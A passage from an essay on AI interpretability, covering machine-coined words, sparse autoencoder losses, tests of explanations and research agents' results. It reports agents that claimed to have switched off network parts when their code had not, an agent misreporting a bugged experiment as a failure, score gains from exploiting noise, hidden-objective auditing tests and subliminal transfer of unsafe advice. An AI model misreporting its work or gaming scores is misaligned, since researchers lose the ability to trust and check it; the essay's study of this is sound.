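| One-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average of all seven | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The descriptions work surprisingly well on average, given that nobody had trained Gemma to describe the words. But the score of 127 percent for wrong answers is suspicious. The concept was that answers should be incorrect, while Gemma described the word as an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, and often to reply with one random word or a string of characters. A model that follows this description will get questions wrong, which explains the high score, but a person who read it would misunderstand the word. A description can therefore reproduce the measured behaviour without capturing the concept.

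Some of the synonyms were stranger, such as "lack", which Gemma gave for the word that meant one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), a follow-up by other researchers, describes them as consistent for the model but making little sense to people. A person can partly see the connection, since a short answer lacks things, but would be unlikely to have predicted it.

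Putting learned vectors into words seems hard in general. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a model to translate "soft prompts", embeddings learned for a particular task, into ordinary language. On average, the translations kept only 32 percent of the soft prompts' performance.

The closest thing to an unfamiliar concept in these experiments is a word that Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained to mean "more probable according to a stronger model", in this case Gemini. Few people could say why Gemini assigns one answer a higher probability than another. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time when prompted with the new word, and 28 percent of the time when given five examples instead. So people can now ask for answers that Gemini rates as more probable, and ask for them to be short as well, without knowing why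 Gemini rates them that way.

### Objections to coining words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim answer several objections to the idea that we need new words. One objection is that existing words are enough, because people can describe any concept at length. They largely accept this but point out that conversation would be awkward if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. Another objection is that a complete map of a network's circuits would make new words unnecessary. They reply that biologists have mapped every neural connection in a species of worm and still don't understand how its nervous system works.

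They also consider the objection that machine concepts will converge on human ones as models improve. They expect the opposite once machines are better than people, because such machines can by definition do things people do not know how to do. Evidence from chess fits both views, since AlphaZero learned familiar concepts as well as some that nobody can yet define.

The history of mathematics gives some support to naming things early. Number theorists named murmurations before anyone could explain them, and the name presumably made it easier to look for the same pattern elsewhere. But anyone could plot a murmuration and see what the name referred to, whereas people who use a trained embedding to refer to a behaviour still have to work out what the embedding means.

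A more serious difficulty is that in all of these experiments, people chose either the responses that defined the new word or the score that sorted them. To name a concept that nobody suspects, researchers would need another source of examples, such as the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred and rejected. The new word would also still be a single vector, though the model can do much more with a word than add it to a total.

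### A score with the unit built in

An agent looking for a better unit of analysis needs a way to tell when it has found one. In Go it could count wins, and for cap sets it could count the points in a set. Nobody has an equally exact measure of how well someone has explained a network, so researchers use stand-ins. The most common is the loss that a sparse autoencoder is trained to minimise. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives the full formula.

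The autoencoder converts a list of activations x into strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, one for each feature in its dictionary. The strengths are never negative and most of them are zero. It then rebuilds the activations by multiplying each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength and adding up the results:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant list of numbers, which the examples below take to be zero, and every direction has length 1. The loss for one input is

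L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that encourages *sparsity*, meaning that few features are active at once, and λ sets how much it counts. (Some versions penalise the number of active features instead.)

For example, let x = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 0.1. A dictionary containing the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild x exactly with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, for a loss of 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.14. If the dictionary also contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can rebuild x using that feature alone with a strength of 1, for a loss of 0.10. Adding a dedicated feature for any common combination therefore reduces the loss. If the first two directions stood for "French" and "cooking", a large enough dictionary would have a lower loss with a separate feature for "French cooking".

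The same preference breaks up a circle. Suppose that the activations are points on a circle of radius 1, that the dictionary has k evenly spaced directions, and that only the nearest one is active for each point. If a point lies at an angle θ from its nearest direction, the best reconstruction has a squared error of sin²θ. The worst-placed points lie halfway between two directions, where θ = π/k, so the largest error is

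sin²(π/k).

This is about 0.19 for 7 directions, 0.024 for 20 and 0.001 for 100. Enlarging the dictionary always improves the score, but the score doesn't indicate that the points form a circle. Someone who plotted the points would see the circle immediately and could describe each point exactly with a single angle. But the formula has no place for an angle, because each of its terms is a strength multiplied by a direction.

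Real autoencoders can use several features at once, so the effect is weaker than in the example. Four directions (up, down, left and right) are enough to rebuild every point on the circle exactly. Their strengths add up to about 1.27 on average, and this total approaches 1 as more directions are added, so splitting the circle further still lowers the penalty, but by less each time. Michaud and colleagues saw this when they trained autoencoders on a circle. The loss improved slightly as they added features, and the autoencoders used dozens of features for the circle before the loss levelled off.

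Michaud and colleagues worry that an autoencoder may use its features to represent continuous shapes instead of finding rarer concepts. In one of their simulations, an autoencoder with 100 million features found only 3 million different things because most of the other features represented a single common shape. The problem disappeared when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, and they do not know which case is closer to real networks. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that autoencoders do at least split such shapes among many features in real models. Calendar years, for example, form a continuous shape, and many overlapping features each respond to a different part of it. Someone who already suspects the shape is there can recover it from how the features behave together.

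The score also does not determine which directions belong in the dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that different training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries. In the circle example, turning all k directions by the same small angle changes every feature but leaves the score the same. The paper's redesigned autoencoder gives more consistent results with less error. But even if every run split the circle in the same places, the dictionary would still represent it as separate pieces.

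Researchers could change the formula to allow circles. An agent would then find them very efficiently, but only because people had already noticed that directions were not enough. A fixed score limits discovery in games and mathematics in the same way.

### Tests that do not name a unit

A better test would measure what an explanation allows someone to do, whatever the explanation consists of. One obvious test is whether they can predict what the network will do on new inputs. But people can often do this from the network's past behaviour without knowing anything about its internals, and a wrong theory can also predict well. Anyone who assumed that KataGo counted liberties correctly would have predicted nearly all its games until someone built a ring of stones. Barez warns that systems trained for accurate prediction may produce "explanations that sound correct but don't help experts catch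 errors". To make the test harder to pass without a correct explanation, testers could choose unusual inputs and count only the improvement over a predictor that has not seen the explanation.

Barez prefers to judge an explanation by whether people can use it to fix something. In his main example, a doctor sees that a model has assumed a tired patient is short of iron, knows that this patient is an exception, and has the system correct the assumption without disturbing other diagnoses. This is a research plan, not a working system. The test has two weaknesses. Ordinary retraining can also change a behaviour without any explanation, and testers notice side effects only where they look.

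An experiment in *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an edit to a model can score well while damaging its output. Mechanist is a team of AI agents for interpretability research. The agents had to make Evo 2, a model that writes DNA, produce proteins with more of a coiled shape called an alpha helix. They found a feature associated with helices and strengthened it, which raised the predicted helix content from 43.8 to 56.6 percent. Strengthening a random feature had no such effect. Strengthening the helix feature further raised the predicted helix content again, but far fewer of the DNA sequences could then be read as a gene. The agents stopped before that point because they were also checking for readable genes, whereas scoring by helix content alone would have favored the more damaging edit.

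Testers can also train a model to pursue a hidden objective and ask investigators who have not been told about it to identify it. The great advantage of this test is that the testers know the right answer. But investigators may succeed by questioning the model, or by guessing the sort of objective that researchers like to plant, without looking inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that interpretability agents can rely entirely on a model's behaviour, and that tools such as activation oracles have not given them clear gains. Relying on behaviour may be fine for catching a dangerous model, but it means that an agent's success at this test is weak evidence about the quality of its units.

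The last possibility is to teach a student network, as Schut and colleagues did when they filtered AlphaZero's concepts, because a good explanation should make the student better at something. However, students can pick up more from a teacher than the lesson contains, which is called *subliminal learning*. Mechanist's agents trained a model to give unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories, collected its answers, and kept only those that a filter judged safe. A student trained on these answers then gave unsafe responses to 48.6 percent of test questions, compared with 20.3 percent for the same model without the training and 18.3 percent for a student that had learned from a normal teacher.

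In this experiment, the student and the teacher started as copies of the same model. AlphaZero's students were earlier versions of their teacher. However, AlphaZero also taught Schut and colleagues' control group, which should have revealed any general inheritance from the teacher. For a new unit, it would be safer to use a student with a different origin and give it only the explanation, not the teacher's outputs.

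All these tests also need a limit on the length of an explanation, because a complete list of a network's weights predicts its behaviour perfectly without explaining it. One option is to count the definition of each new term towards that length, but only once. An agent could then define "circle" and describe each input with one angle where it would otherwise need a hundred directions. A term that shortened the explanations of many behaviours by more than the length of its own definition would be a new concept in the sense used for games and mathematics.

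### What research agents have done so far

Agents already do a good deal of interpretability research. The experiment most like FunSearch or AlphaEvolve is described in the LessWrong post *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*. A researcher told Claude Opus 4.6 to improve sparse autoencoders on an artificial benchmark and left it running overnight. The benchmark mixes about 16,000 known features and scores an autoencoder from 0 to 1 on whether its features are active exactly when they should be. The best existing design scored 0.88. Claude reached 0.95 by morning and 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher. The final score matched that of a probe trained on the right answers.

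The most impressive step came from a 2010 paper on an older way of learning dictionaries, which the researcher had never heard of. Claude found the paper, adapted its algorithm so that the autoencoder refined its first estimate in several steps, and combined it with a modern design. Several of Claude's other improvements came from the researcher's hints or existing code. Claude also made a bad mistake by confidently reporting that an idea had failed when a bug had stopped the experiment from testing anything.

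The researcher's results on real language models were mixed, so it is not yet clear that the improvements help there, and a proper test of a single change can cost more than $1,000. Even a complete success would not have produced a new unit. The benchmark's true features are directions by construction, so an agent that suspected they were something else would have been wrong.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve in a similar way. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave AlphaEvolve an existing type of probe to start from, and it evolved one that beat the other baselines. The result is a better version of an existing tool. In the comments on the Claude experiment, one of the DeepMind researchers says that a large early gain in their own automated search came from exploiting random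 variation. The researcher suspects this is common because agents can try many more ideas than people can.

Other experiments test whether agents can use the existing units. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents a dictionary of 131,072 features from a Google model and asked them to find the feature that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text. For each measure, the table compares the best agent's choices with those of experts.

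| Measure | Best agent | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| How prominent the feature is when the concept appears | 75.4 | 100 |
| How well it distinguishes the concept from similar things | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| How much it brings out the concept when strengthened | 31.5 | 57.8 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding a feature that correlates with a concept, but much worse at finding one that makes the model express it. They also often misread their own measurements. In a looser task of this kind, described in *you and your research agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire gave an agent a DNA model and a ready-made sparse autoencoder and asked for "interesting" features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) combines finding features with explaining them, again starting from existing features and neurons.

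*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent on circuits whose workings are already known. The circuits come from 84 small networks that other researchers had made from written programs. The agent received a list of each circuit's parts and had to explain them. With the best of four language models, it chose the right one of five categories for 79 percent of the parts, and with another it identified what the whole circuit does in 83 percent of cases. Its hypotheses were usually sensible, and it failed more often when it tried to test them. Khan and colleagues hid the five categories until the agent had formed its own hypotheses, which gave it some freedom of vocabulary, but every answer was then scored as one of the five.

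Scores are harder to trust when the answers come from published research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain the parts of six circuits that people had already studied, and it looked competitive with the experts. But when they asked the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, about the most famous of these circuits, it listed the parts by number and gave their functions without running an experiment. The agent did not rely on memory alone, since its explanations got much worse when the researchers replaced most of its experimental data with noise. However, a simpler system that received one batch of results and could not run its own experiments did about as well as the agent.

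The published answers used for scoring were not always right either, so an agent could score better by copying a wrong label than by noticing the problem. For example, researchers had labelled one part of a circuit as attending to the previous word, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 other texts, the part attended most to the previous word in only 42 percent of cases.

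Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a clever test that doesn't rely on human judgement. If two parts of a network do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the network's output, so a good explanation should group together parts that can be swapped. On this test, the experts' groups scored better than random ones, and the agent's groups usually scored in between. But the test works only on *attention heads*, the components that move information between words in a language model. People designed attention heads as part of the network's architecture, and a computation spread across half of one head and a third of another would not show up in any grouping of heads.

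### The best case for the agents

Mechanist comes closest to a new concept. A language model may have learned that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey but, when asked where it is, answer "Los Angeles" after reading that someone called James believes this. It may also answer "New Jersey" when asked what James believes. Mechanist's agents traced the abilities to report facts and to report beliefs to different attention heads in Pythia-1B, a small model. Switching off one head reduced accuracy about James's belief from 86 to 34 percent. Switching off three others reduced accuracy about the facts from 78 to 21 percent. Neither change did much harm to the model's general language ability.

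The agents found similar "belief heads" in another family of models and used them to correct mistakes. Strengthening the relevant heads improved accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in the smallest model they tried, while a hint in the prompt improved it by only 1.6 points. In the largest, which was still small by current standards, strengthening the heads improved accuracy by 3.5 points. So the idea of a belief head is useful beyond the case it came from. But a belief head is a new kind of attention head, found with a library of 32 existing methods. Wang, Fang and colleagues also recommend that people set the goals and the criteria for success.

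None of the agents in these experiments proposed a new unit of analysis. In most cases they could not have submitted one, because they had to choose a feature from a list or label a part they were given.

One reason for optimism is that the agents are improving quickly. In SAEScientist-Bench, models' scores correlate closely with their general ability, and the models in all these experiments were weaker than those behind the proofs of late 2026. Agents also read more widely than any specialist, as the 2010 algorithm shows, and a better unit might well come from a branch of geometry or physics that few interpretability researchers know. Networks are also easier to experiment on than gravity was for Einstein, because an agent can copy a network, run it on any input, and change any weight to see what happens.

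The unit distance problem is also somewhat encouraging, because nobody told OpenAI's model which objects to use, and a proof would count regardless of which ones it used. If an interpretability test also left the choice of objects open, an agent might abandon directions as readily as the model abandoned fixed number systems.

Sceptics can reply that nobody can check an explanation of a network nearly as rigorously as mathematicians could check that proof. In his talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, the computer scientist Chenhao Tan says that by 2025 the difficulty had moved from getting agents to run experiments to knowing whether to trust the agents. Some reported switching off parts of a network when their code showed that they had not. An agent that proposes an unfamiliar unit will be even harder to check, because reviewers will not know roughly what to expect.

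The sceptics also have a good argument that agents learn the field's habits along with its results. Mechanist draws its hypotheses partly from a collection of 13,000 studies, and most research on networks has been about neurons, attention heads and directions. The researcher who had Claude work on autoencoders found that it kept building on the first things that worked and needed a push to try anything very different. Through self-play, AlphaGo could correct the habits it learned from people, but interpretability agents don't yet have a similar independent check.

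The optimists are probably right that agents could think of a new unit, since a language model can easily suggest that a concept is a circle. But the suggestion would fail under current scores, as the sceptics say. Progress therefore depends less on the agents than on whether people can build a test that identifies a better unit when one is proposed.

Researchers could start by building networks like those Khan and colleagues used, from programs whose natural parts are neither directions nor attention heads. Preferably, no published paper would describe programs of that kind, so that an agent could not remember the answer. One agent would get the network and its raw activations, but no dictionary of features or list of parts. Researchers would score its explanation on whether it was short, predicted unusual behaviour and allowed clean edits. A second agent would get the same task and a sparse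 autoencoder. If the first agent scored higher, and its explanation used the parts that the researchers had built in, it would have found a unit that nobody had given it. The researchers would already have known about that unit, but the agent would have had to notice that the usual parts were the wrong ones.
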